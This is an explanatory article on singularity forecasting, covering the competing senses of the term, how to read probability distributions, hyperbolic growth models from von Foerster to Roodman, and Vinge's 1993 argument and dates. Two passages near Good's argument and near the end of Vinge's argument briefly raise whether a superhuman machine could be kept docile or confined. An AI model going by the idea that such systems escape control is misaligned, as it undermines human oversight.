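# Singularity Forecasting: Predicting When Smarter-than-Human Intelligence Will Be Created

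## What is being predicted

Singularity forecasting is the attempt to predict the year in which something smarter than any human will first exist, and to judge how certain that prediction can be. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the runaway change he expected to follow. Futurists, AI researchers and professional forecasters have predicted dates that are decades apart, partly because they disagree about how fast technology is advancing and partly because they use the same word for different events.

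*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term, including a crisis caused by growing complexity and the moment when progress stops speeding up and starts to slow. Anders Sandberg noted that Vinge's essay alone uses several of them. He found three main groupings: accelerating change, a horizon past which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had already drawn the same division and separated a modest core claim from a strong one in each school. People who work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) now rarely use the word "singularity", according to the introductory site AISafety.info. But the three ideas are still in use, and each implies a different event to predict.

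### Three senses of the word

Accelerating change is the sense most closely associated with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that each advance in technology speeds up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the coming decades. The strong version, as Yudkowsky states it, holds that technology follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when it will cross a given threshold.

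This sense encourages forecasters to give dates without defining the event they are dating. A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year has no special point on its curve, so the forecaster has to choose one. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, chose the point at which technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. His book of the same year, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, calls the Singularity "a future period", meaning a span of years with no obvious start date.

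Vinge used "Singularity" to mean a prediction horizon, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Yudkowsky explains the reasoning with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. Likewise, to predict the future after a mind smarter than all of us appears, you would have to be as smart as that mind. The event to be predicted is therefore the appearance of the first such mind, which creates the horizon. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. One can estimate when the horizon will be reached without knowing what lies beyond it.

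The third sense, the intelligence explosion, comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

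Yudkowsky compares the strong version of this claim, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, to a nuclear chain reaction. If ten improvements lead to nine more, and those nine to about eight, the process dies out after roughly a hundred in all. If ten lead to eleven, and those to about twelve, it continues until it meets a physical limit. On this view, the event being predicted is the moment when the average passes one. That could happen while machines are still worse than people at many other tasks, or long after the first machine has outdone the best humans, if better designs turn out to be hard to find.

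Yudkowsky complained that writers mix the three ideas together. He argued that their core claims support each other but their strong claims conflict. For example, extending today's computing trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the prediction horizon, which holds that nobody can outguess such minds, and the intelligence explosion, which holds that they would make progress outpace the old trend. A measured trend can therefore at best date the arrival of the first smarter-than-human mind, and is much weaker evidence about anything later.

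Some authors also use "singularity" in its mathematical sense. Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, defines a singularity as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, and adds that the laws of physics will likely prevent one in the strict sense. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) separates a "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong" one, in which it approaches infinity by a finite date. Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought infinite progress plausible, and regretted that the word had led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. The opening question is about the weak singularity, which requires nothing infinite.

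### A chain of milestones

Writers who agree on what "singularity" means may still disagree about how long it lasts. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Technological Singularity*, concluded that all careful accounts share superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity, but noted that the transition takes a few hours in some accounts and decades in others. If it takes decades, a forecast of a single year is ambiguous unless the forecaster says which part of the transition will happen that year.

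It helps to divide the transition into four milestones. Human-level AI can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Automated AI research means that AI systems design their successors without needing people. Superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usage, exceeds human intelligence by a wide margin. After that comes a visible transformation of society, when science, the economy and ordinary life have changed so much that the change is obvious without testing AI systems. The order isn't entirely fixed. Automated AI research might come before human-level AI if systems master AI research while they remain poor at other occupations.

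Good thought that the step from human-level to ultraintelligent machines would be small. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good accepted the economic argument but thought Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build such a machine, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

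Another argument for a short gap doesn't require feedback. Sandberg formalises a sketch of Yudkowsky's in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line, $Y(t) = a + bt$. Suppose the ordinary adult scores 100 on some invented scale, the cleverest person scores 105, and machines start at 0 and gain one point a year. The machines would take a century to reach the ordinary adult but only five more years to reach the cleverest person. This would look like a sudden jump to onlookers, who notice differences near their own level far more than differences among weak machines. The argument depends on the human range being narrow compared with the distance the machines have already covered. If the range is wide, or if each point takes longer to gain than the last, the gap could last for decades.

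Writers on AI call this transition to superintelligence the takeoff. A takeoff is "hard" if it is sudden and "soft" if it is gradual. Its speed is a separate question from its starting date, so two people can agree on one and disagree on the other.

The last milestone is the hardest to assign to a particular year. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. But drug trials and factory construction take time, so the world might look much the same for a while after the first superintelligence. Parts of the transformation could also come early. Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs before anything superhuman existed.

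In 2005, Kurzweil expected nonbiological intelligence to match the range and subtlety of human intelligence by about 2030. He called this "just the precursor" to the Singularity, which he set at 2045, when he expected the nonbiological intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Two forecasters who both accepted Kurzweil's entire picture could therefore give dates fifteen years apart without disagreeing, if one was predicting human-level machine intelligence and the other the Singularity. With a slower takeoff, the gap would be several decades.

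AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) finds it unclear why the events Kurzweil predicts for the early 2030s would not already count as a profound and disruptive transformation, if those of the mid-2040s do. This objection seems right, and it applies to other forecasts too, because any date for "the Singularity" depends on a judgement about how much change is enough, which a growth curve cannot settle.

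### Routes that do not run through AI

Vinge's definition covers greater-than-human intelligence produced by any technology, and he listed AI as one of four routes to it. Large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that their users could reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

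He grouped networks and interfaces under the name "intelligence amplification" and thought this probably a much easier road than pure AI, because in humans the hardest development problems already have solutions. Even in 1993, he wrote, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. (That example also shows why a forecaster needs to say whether "smarter than any human" means a human alone or a human with tools.)

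Most forecasts now concern AI alone, and the main argument for this is that brains are hard to upgrade. Hutter holds that physical and biological limits probably rule out a singularity through drugs or genetic engineering. He thinks a brain with computers attached could grow without obvious limit, but he gives brain-computer interfaces only a temporary role because all the growth would be in the artificial part and the biological part would end up superfluous. Kurzweil argues that connections between neurons, at about 200 transactions a second, are at least a million times slower than electronics, and that their capacity is essentially fixed while that of machines keeps doubling.

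AI is also more practical to forecast than human enhancement. Forecasters can extend long series of measurements of computer hardware and AI systems, but they have nothing comparable for human enhancement. And a child with an engineered genome would need about twenty years to grow up before anyone could judge the result.

Leaving out the other routes has a small drawback, because enhanced humans could also start an intelligence explosion, as the online forum LessWrong notes in its entry on the term. Any of the four routes would count as Vinge's event, so the probability that AI surpasses everyone by a given year is a lower bound on the probability of that event.

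### How to read a forecast

A single year conveys very little about what a forecaster believes. A fuller answer is an arrival distribution, which gives the probability that the event will have happened by each of a series of years. The table below shows invented distributions for two forecasters, A and B, who mean the same event and have agreed on resolution criteria, the written conditions under which it counts as having happened.

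| By the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Either one, if the event happens by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 4% | 10% |
| 2040 | 24% | 12% | 30% |
| 2050 | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% | 63% |
| 2080 | 64% | 32% | 80% |
| 2100 | 80% | 40% | 100% |
| After 2100, or never | 20% | 60% | – |

The probabilities accumulate down each column, so the chance that A gives to the 2040s is the difference between two rows, 40% minus 24%, or 16%. A's median year is 2060, which means she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. She puts a quarter of her probability before about 2041 and another quarter after the mid-2090s, so the median is not a prediction that it will happen in 2060, and an arrival in 2045 or 2090 would hardly count against her forecast.

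B has no median year this century because his probability never reaches 50%. His average date doesn't help either, because there is no finite average if there is any chance that the event never happens. This is one reason forecasters report medians.

The right-hand column shows each forecast on the assumption that the event happens by 2100, calculated by dividing each entry by the entry for 2100. For 2050, that is 40 divided by 80 for A and 20 divided by 40 for B. Both come to 50%, and their conditional forecasts are identical at every date. A thinks the event likely this century and B thinks it unlikely, but if a survey asked "assuming it happens by 2100, when?", both would give a median of 2050, because the question leaves out whether it will happen. Without the assumption, A's median would be ten years later.

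Other assumptions also shift the numbers. Suppose A's figures include a 10% chance that war or law halts AI research and prevents any arrival before 2100. If she assumes no halt, she divides each figure by 0.9. Her figure for 2050 rises from 40% to 44%, and her median moves from 2060 to about 2055. Readers therefore need to check what each forecaster assumed before comparing their medians.

Medians also move as time passes. Suppose 2040 ends without the event and A has learned nothing else relevant. She must drop the 24% she had assigned to the years up to then and scale up the remaining 76% to make 100%. Her new median is the year when her original column reaches 62% (24% plus half of 76%), which is in the late 2070s. That is about seventeen years later than her old median, although she made no error and has not changed her mind about how the technology works.

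## Early predictions and growth curves that reach infinity, from 1958

The word "singularity" entered this subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of the electronic computer who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. He wrote that these gave the impression of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

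We can't know exactly what von Neumann meant, because the sentence is Ulam's paraphrase. Ulam (1957) wrote to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had hurried the first draft to meet a deadline. The sentence before the paraphrase concerns von Neumann's fear that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science, so he was probably thinking of social change too fast for old assumptions to survive. He mentioned neither thinking machines nor a date. Vinge, who quoted the passage in 1993 and gave the word its present meaning, also thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind.

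In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. A function that simply grows to infinity has a simpler kind of singularity, called a pole. If von Neumann chose the term with care, he was describing unpredictability more than infinite growth, though he and Ulam may not have intended the technical sense.

Ulam also wrote that von Neumann, who knew a great deal of history, made forecasts by extending it forwards with "a sort of analytic continuation", a mathematical method for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. Most of his guesses about the Second World War were right. He then thought another calamity was extremely likely almost as soon as the war ended, but none came.

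### Good's argument and its date

By April 1963, I. J. Good had a first draft of his paper on the intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one. Von Neumann's remark had lacked such a mechanism. Good wrote that people would not need to invent anything more after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

This argument gives no date, because it concerns what happens after that first machine exists. On timing, Good had only rough considerations about money and hardware. He estimated that simulating every neuron in a person would cost about $100 billion, at ten dollars a neuron. He doubted that anyone would pay more than a "millikeynes", or about £100 million. (An earlier writer had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100 billion or more to the world.) But he expected that by about 1980 people and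 machines working closely together would achieve enough to attract large grants, and that big computers would run at a billion pulses a second.

Good concluded that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, so his median year was 2000 at the latest. He said that his conclusions on such a subject had to be mainly his own opinions. Nobody built the machine in time, but a forecaster who gives an event slightly more than a 50% chance should expect to be wrong almost half the time, so this miss is weak evidence against his judgement. His guess about the design has held up better. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly by reinforcement, and AI companies now build neural networks.

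Other AI pioneers made bolder predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until Deep Blue in 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. Machines were still far short of both goals when those periods ended.

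### How a quantity can become infinite on a particular date

Feedback like Good's has a simple mathematical form, which allows a forecaster to calculate a date. Start with ordinary exponential growth, in which a quantity $N$ grows by the same percentage every year:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN, \qquad N = N_0 e^{rt}$$

A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at fixed intervals and is finite at every date. Kurzweil's curves are exponential, so they contain no singularity in the mathematical sense.

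Now let the percentage growth rate itself rise in proportion to $N$. If $N$ doubles, so does the rate:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN^2$$

Dividing both sides by $N^2$ shows that $1/N$ falls by the same amount, $a$, every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line reaches zero on a definite date. If that date is $T$, then

$$\frac{1}{N} = a(T - t), \qquad N = \frac{1}{a(T - t)}$$

When $1/N$ reaches zero, $N$ is infinite. This is hyperbolic growth. The table compares the two kinds of growth for a quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows by 1% a year.

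| Years elapsed | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 87.5 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.72 | infinite |

Each hyperbolic doubling takes half the time that remains, so infinitely many doublings fit into a hundred years.

If $dN/dt = aN^{1+\varepsilon}$, then $N$ reaches infinity in a finite time for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, not just when the exponent is 2. The time left is $1/(\varepsilon g)$, where $g$ is the current growth rate. With growth at 1% a year, that is 100 years if $\varepsilon = 1$ and 1,000 years if $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Predicting a date therefore requires measuring how strongly the growth rate depends on size, which is much harder than measuring the growth rate itself.

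### Doomsday in 2026

The best-known forecast of this kind was about human population rather than machines. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published it in *Science* in November 1960 under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and space. The three argued that people, unlike fruit flies, can communicate, form coalitions and jointly improve their conditions, so more people might mean faster growth. *1960*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the same feedback working through technology. A larger generation makes more inventions, which support an even larger generation.

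They tested this on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and obtained the formula

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where $t$ is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the hyperbola derived above. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7%, over a period that included several technological revolutions. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* converts 2026.87 to 13 November 2026 and calls the article's title a public-relations masterpiece. The stated error on the date was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke. (It was also von Foerster's 115th birthday.)

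Their other extrapolations suggest that they did not take the prediction entirely seriously. Running the formula backwards, they found that the population had been a single person about 200 billion years ago, which is much longer than any astronomer's estimate of the age of the universe. They also predicted that their great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death rather than starve. Their serious purpose was to argue for population control, with families of just over two children, but Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* presented the calculation as earnest scholarship.

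The forecast did well for a while. A 1987 article on the subject, which Stuart Umpleby lists among the follow-ups in *Science*, was subtitled *Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to doomsday. It fell below the curve around 2000, according to *End of the world in 2026?*. The formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion.

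The cause of the failure was visible much sooner in the growth rate. Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The formula requires annual growth of about $0.99/(2026.87 - t)$ in year $t$, which is 1.7% in 1968, 2.1% in 1980 and 14% in 2020. From 1980 onwards, it required faster growth than had ever occurred. Population stayed above the curve for years after that only because earlier growth had put it ahead. Anyone who checked the forecast against the number of people in 1990 would have thought it accurate, although the feedback behind it had stopped working. Richer people were having fewer children, so better technology no longer made the population grow faster.

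The date was also less certain than its stated error of five and a half years implied. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve that reaches infinity around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits the population record reasonably well. The stated error covers scatter around the chosen formula but not the possibility that the formula is wrong.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of machine learning, applied the same kind of equation to AI, but derived it from assumptions about researchers and computers rather than fitting it to historical data. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff 1985) first sets out a series of milestones. He thought the main bottleneck, a general theory of problem solving, could take from one to fifty years to develop. Machines that improve themselves and machines that read English might follow within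 five to ten years, and machines near human ability in fields such as mathematics and science a few years later. He allowed roughly another ten years to build enough of them to match the whole community of computer scientists.

His model starts from that point. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with $c = 1$ at the start. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and $R$ the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

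$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

The left-hand equation describes money buying new researchers, at a price that falls as computing gets cheaper. The right-hand one makes computing get cheaper faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff set $A$ at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would double computing power per dollar every four years, roughly the pace of the time. Combining the two gives

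$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

Once $c$ is large, the $c^2$ term dominates and growth is hyperbolic. If yearly spending is enough to buy a tenth of the original community at starting prices ($R = 0.1$), $c$ becomes infinite after about 11 years. Spending ten times as much shortens this to under five years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to about 21 years.

To get a calendar date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion dollars. Prices that halve every four years fall about a thousandfold in forty years, so the same machines would cost 100 million dollars in 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on puts the infinity point around 2036. The wait for cheaper hardware takes up forty of the fifty-one years from 1985, so the date depends much more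 on the ordinary price trend than on the explosive part of the model. The calculation also assumes that someone has found the general theory by then.

Solomonoff didn't believe growth would actually become infinite, and wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down. He predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He compared the effect to getting a century's major advances, including relativity, aircraft, lasers and computers, in a single year.

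The model's weakest assumption is that each doubling of computing power per dollar is as easy as the last. If each doubling instead needed twice as much research as the one before, $x$ would grow only in proportion to $c$, and $c$ would grow exponentially, with no infinity point. The singularity therefore depends on how quickly research gets harder. Solomonoff acknowledged that his only evidence about undiscovered technologies was past performance.

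### Twelve thousand years of economic growth

Population stopped following the hyperbola because people used their wealth to live more comfortably instead of having more children. Total economic output might therefore be better to measure. Roodman says that in 2000 the economist Robin Hanson became the first to study output over such a long period.

Hanson found that a few exponential modes of growth (hunting, farming and industry), each about a hundred times faster than the one before, fit the record well without a hyperbola. The growth rate is steady within a mode and jumps when the next begins, so output accelerates over the long run without ever becoming infinite. Each earlier mode had multiplied output a few hundred times before the next began. He suggested that if the pattern continued, a new mode might begin within a century and double the economy in days instead of years. He called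 the evidence for this weak, which is reasonable because it consists of two past transitions.

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, revisited the hyperbolic growth curve in 2020 and added randomness to it. His data run from 10,000 BCE, when he puts world output at 1.6 billion dollars (four million people living on 400 dollars a year), to 2019, when it was about 74 trillion dollars. His model treats the Black Death and the industrial revolution as random shocks with lasting effects, whereas a smooth curve treats them as measurement errors. In his model, a plague delays later growth and an early invention brings it forward. He estimated how strongly growth depended on output, then ran the model thousands of times to see when simulated output became infinite.

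When the model started from 10,000 BCE, the median year of explosion was 1527. When it started from the known output of 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance of no explosion ever was about one in $10^{69}$. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, reports that the model assigns a 50% probability to growth of at least 30% a year by 2043, whereas standard extrapolations predict annual growth of about 3% or less.

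Roodman was cautious about these numbers, and a test he designed shows why. For each date in the record, he fitted the model to earlier data only and checked where actual output fell among the simulated paths. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly across the percentiles. But output was in the top tenth in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and low at all four dates since 1990. Output grew faster in the nineteenth century than the earlier record implied, and more slowly in recent decades. Since the forecast of 2047 depends on growth speeding up again soon, the recent misses count most against it. The 16-year range also leaves out uncertainty about the form of the equation, which is the main source of uncertainty.

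Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), adds that the infinities disappear if the model also tracks natural resources. Explosive growth can then turn into collapse as the economy exhausts them. He concludes that growth has tended to be unstable over the long run and that a wide range of futures is possible, which is more defensible than predicting a date. His conclusion also casts doubt on the assumption that economies naturally grow by a few percent a year, since they have done so only for the last century or two.

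### Fitting the curve to AI

Pedersen (2026) revived the hyperbola in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, which is close to a parody. Pedersen fitted a hyperbola to each of five measures of AI progress and published a countdown precise to the millisecond, while admitting the exercise was "unhinged". The measures were scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam for language models), the amount of text a dollar buys, the gap between major releases, the share of code written by the programming assistant Copilot, and the number of preprints about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

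Cam Pedersen's method was more careful than the countdown suggests. He counted a series only if the hyperbola fitted it best when it reached infinity at some finite date. A hyperbola that reaches infinity in the very distant future is almost a straight line, so if a series is really straight, the fit keeps improving as that date moves later, and any date the forecaster reports is just where the search stopped. Four of the five series failed this test. The count of preprints passed and gave Tuesday 18 July 2034.

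When a reader pointed out that three of the exam scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them, but the date didn't change because the scores had never affected it. He concluded that machines were improving steadily while people's excitement about them was accelerating. There is some support for the claim about excitement. The claim about steady improvement has little, because an exam score cannot go above 100%, so it cannot follow a hyperbola however fast the machines improve, and the Copilot series had only two data points.

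A more serious attempt had failed the year before. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, a LessWrong post, used the research organisation METR's measurements of AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system can complete at a stated success rate. Hyperbolas with five different exponents gave dates for an infinite horizon ranging from November 2025 to December 2027, including 15 November 2026, two days after von Foerster's doomsday. The hyperbola appeared to fit much better than an exponential.

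A commenter then found that the author had fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, so the errors were not comparable. When both were fitted to the raw horizons, the exponential had a total error of 0.107, against 0.141 for one of the hyperbolas. The author checked and agreed. The dates would have been unreliable even without this mistake, because the choice of exponent alone moved them by two years and the data did not show which exponent was right. By October 2026, the first two dates had passed and the horizons were still finite.

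### The same exercise with a levelling-off

Curve fitting can just as easily lead to the opposite conclusion. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, used logistic curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then level off at a ceiling. They modelled the history of AI as a sum of three such curves, one for each wave of enthusiasm since 1950:

$$L(t) = a_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{a_i}{1 + e^{-(t - m_i)/w_i}}$$

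Here $a_i$ is the height that each wave adds, $m_i$ is its midpoint, when growth is fastest, and $w_i$ measures how slowly it rises. Fitting the formula to the cumulative number of notable AI systems up to 2023 gives midpoints of about 1957, 1993 and 2024. Jin and colleagues expect the present wave to fade between 2035 and 2040 without a fundamental breakthrough, and conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

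The data ended before the midpoint of the third wave, so the levelling-off is assumed by the formula rather than observed. Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. With the fitted value of $w_3$, 4.33 years, you could double the ceiling and move the midpoint three years later and hardly alter the early part of the curve. The paper also tested a log-periodic power law, a formula from the study of financial crashes that, unlike a logistic curve, has a critical date built in. It explained 99.95% of the variation, against 99.96% for the three logistic curves, so the data give little basis for choosing between them. Its average percentage error was noticeably worse, but that mostly reflects how well it matched the small early numbers, which are of little use for forecasting the 2030s.

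The forecast also leaves out a fourth wave, which the authors expect and which is the event most likely to overturn the forecast. Each earlier wave overlapped with the next. If a fourth began in 2030, the authors could add another term to the formula, and the predicted decline would disappear.

Fits like these still show that two thousand years of population and twelve thousand years of output do not follow a single exponential, so growth has sped up over the long run. A good hyperbolic fit also implies that the pattern must break before its date $T$, since nothing real becomes infinite. The equation may fail decades before $T$, as von Foerster's did. The fit cannot show whether faster growth, a plateau or a collapse will follow.

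Even a growth curve that fit the data perfectly would not show when a mind smarter than any human will arrive, because there is no known level of population, output, or number of papers or systems at which a machine matches a person. Solomonoff did include such a level, by estimating the cost of hardware as powerful as a brain. In his model, human-level machines exist more than a decade before the infinity point.

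## Vinge names the event and dates it, 1982 to 2007

Von Neumann had used "singularity" to describe accelerating progress in general. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, used the word for the creation of a superhuman mind and gave the years in which he expected it to happen.

### The word

Vinge first met the problem of imagining a smarter mind when he was writing fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!", which the magazine *Analog* published in March 1966, is about a chimpanzee that experimenters raise to human intelligence by linking its brain to a computer. When he then tried to sell a story about a superintelligent human, the editor John W. Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author can invent a faster spaceship without knowing how to build one, but inventing the thoughts of someone smarter than the author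 is much harder.

Vinge recalled first using "singularity" for this event in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University. In a 2008 interview, David Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that the roboticist Hans Moravec told him there that he agreed with everything except the choice of word. The evidence for this date is Vinge's memory, although he had already mentioned what was probably the same meeting in an email discussion with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). There he recalled an audience member at AAAI-82, the 1982 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, who thought that one version of the Singularity had happened centuries ago.

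Vinge first used the term in print in a column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, which he called his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the column, quoted in the entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

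The word "singularity" compares the event to a point where equations stop working. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives an infinite density at the centre of a black hole, which most physicists take as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. In a 1998 reply to a group of critics, Vinge explained that he had meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. He thought the word's greatest weakness was that it suggested something going to infinity.

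Some of Vinge's readers preferred to call the singularity a horizon. Mike Lorrey argued in the email discussion that people's ability to see ahead would grow along with their intelligence, so the singularity would always be in the future. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human might experience it that way. But he expected a change so large that it might be wrong to think of them as the same person afterward, and he compared it to the growth of a four-cell embryo into a child. The choice of word matters for forecasting because a forecaster can put a date on the creation of the first superhuman mind, but not on a horizon that keeps receding.

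Vinge's novels had to get around the difficulty Campbell had raised. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), according to the SF Encyclopedia, the characters use devices that suspend time and so skip the period when the Singularity seems to have happened. *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *A Deepness in the Sky* divide the galaxy into zones, which Vinge described to the magazine Strange Horizons as "a very tunable restriction on progress". In the Slow Zone, technology reaches its limits after a few hundred years, and people remember our time as an era of failed dreams.

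### The argument of 1993

Vinge set out his reasoning in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He began with four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, computer networks, human-computer interfaces, and biology. Having several routes gave him further confidence, since if one failed, the others would remain.

This reason is weaker than it looks, because the routes aren't independent. If each had a separate 50% chance of failing, all four would fail only one time in sixteen, but if they always succeeded or failed together, all four would fail half the time. Vinge wrote that the first three depended largely on better computer hardware. In a 2003 note, included when *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted the essay as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2013), he added that the biological route also depends on hardware, indirectly.

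Computer hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades, and Vinge wrote that he based his forecast "largely on this trend". He did no calculation, but he cited Moravec's estimate that computers would match the power of the brain in ten to forty years. Most participants at a workshop in 1992 had accepted that estimate. It gives a range of 2002 to 2032, which is close to the window Vinge chose, though he didn't say that it was his source.

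Vinge expected the software to take many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. On this reasoning, the hardware trend gives roughly the earliest date. He did not estimate how long the software would take, so the trend is little help in estimating the latest date.

Vinge had little doubt that if people could build human-equivalent machines, they could build superhuman ones shortly afterwards. He distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-equivalent one that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would live through a year in about half a minute. A "strongly superhuman" mind would think in ways that no increase in speed could produce, just as a dog's mind wouldn't arrive at human insights even if it ran for a thousand years. Vinge thought the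 strong kind was the better guide to life after the Singularity. Faster hardware leads naturally to the weak kind, but he had no comparable argument that the strong kind would follow soon.

He expected progress to speed up sharply after that, by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a change through the survival or death of the animals that have it. People can imagine the outcome and discard bad ideas, which is thousands of times faster. Machines that simulate outcomes even faster should bring a similar jump, and they would also work on building more intelligent machines.

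The last step in Vinge's argument was that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A government that bans one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. Vinge thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He also doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman machine safely confined, or control it with built-in rules without making it less capable than its rivals.

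This is a reasonable argument that no country would give up permanently while others continued, but it doesn't rule out politics affecting the date. If the leading developers all slowed down for ten years, the Singularity could still be inevitable but arrive later than Vinge predicted.

### Thirty years, or 2030

The abstract of the 1993 paper contains its best-known forecast, that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. The writer Charles Platt had complained to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" is hard to prove wrong if people renew it every year. Vinge accepted the point and added calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event occurred before 2005 or after 2030.

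The thirty years ended in March 2023. No machine, network or enhanced person had surpassed the best humans across nearly all intellectual work by then, so this forecast failed. Vinge wrote in the body of the paper that superhuman intelligence would be created within the thirty years. In the abstract he predicted only the "means" to create it, and that wording could be defended if a superhuman machine later turns out to run on the computers of 2023.

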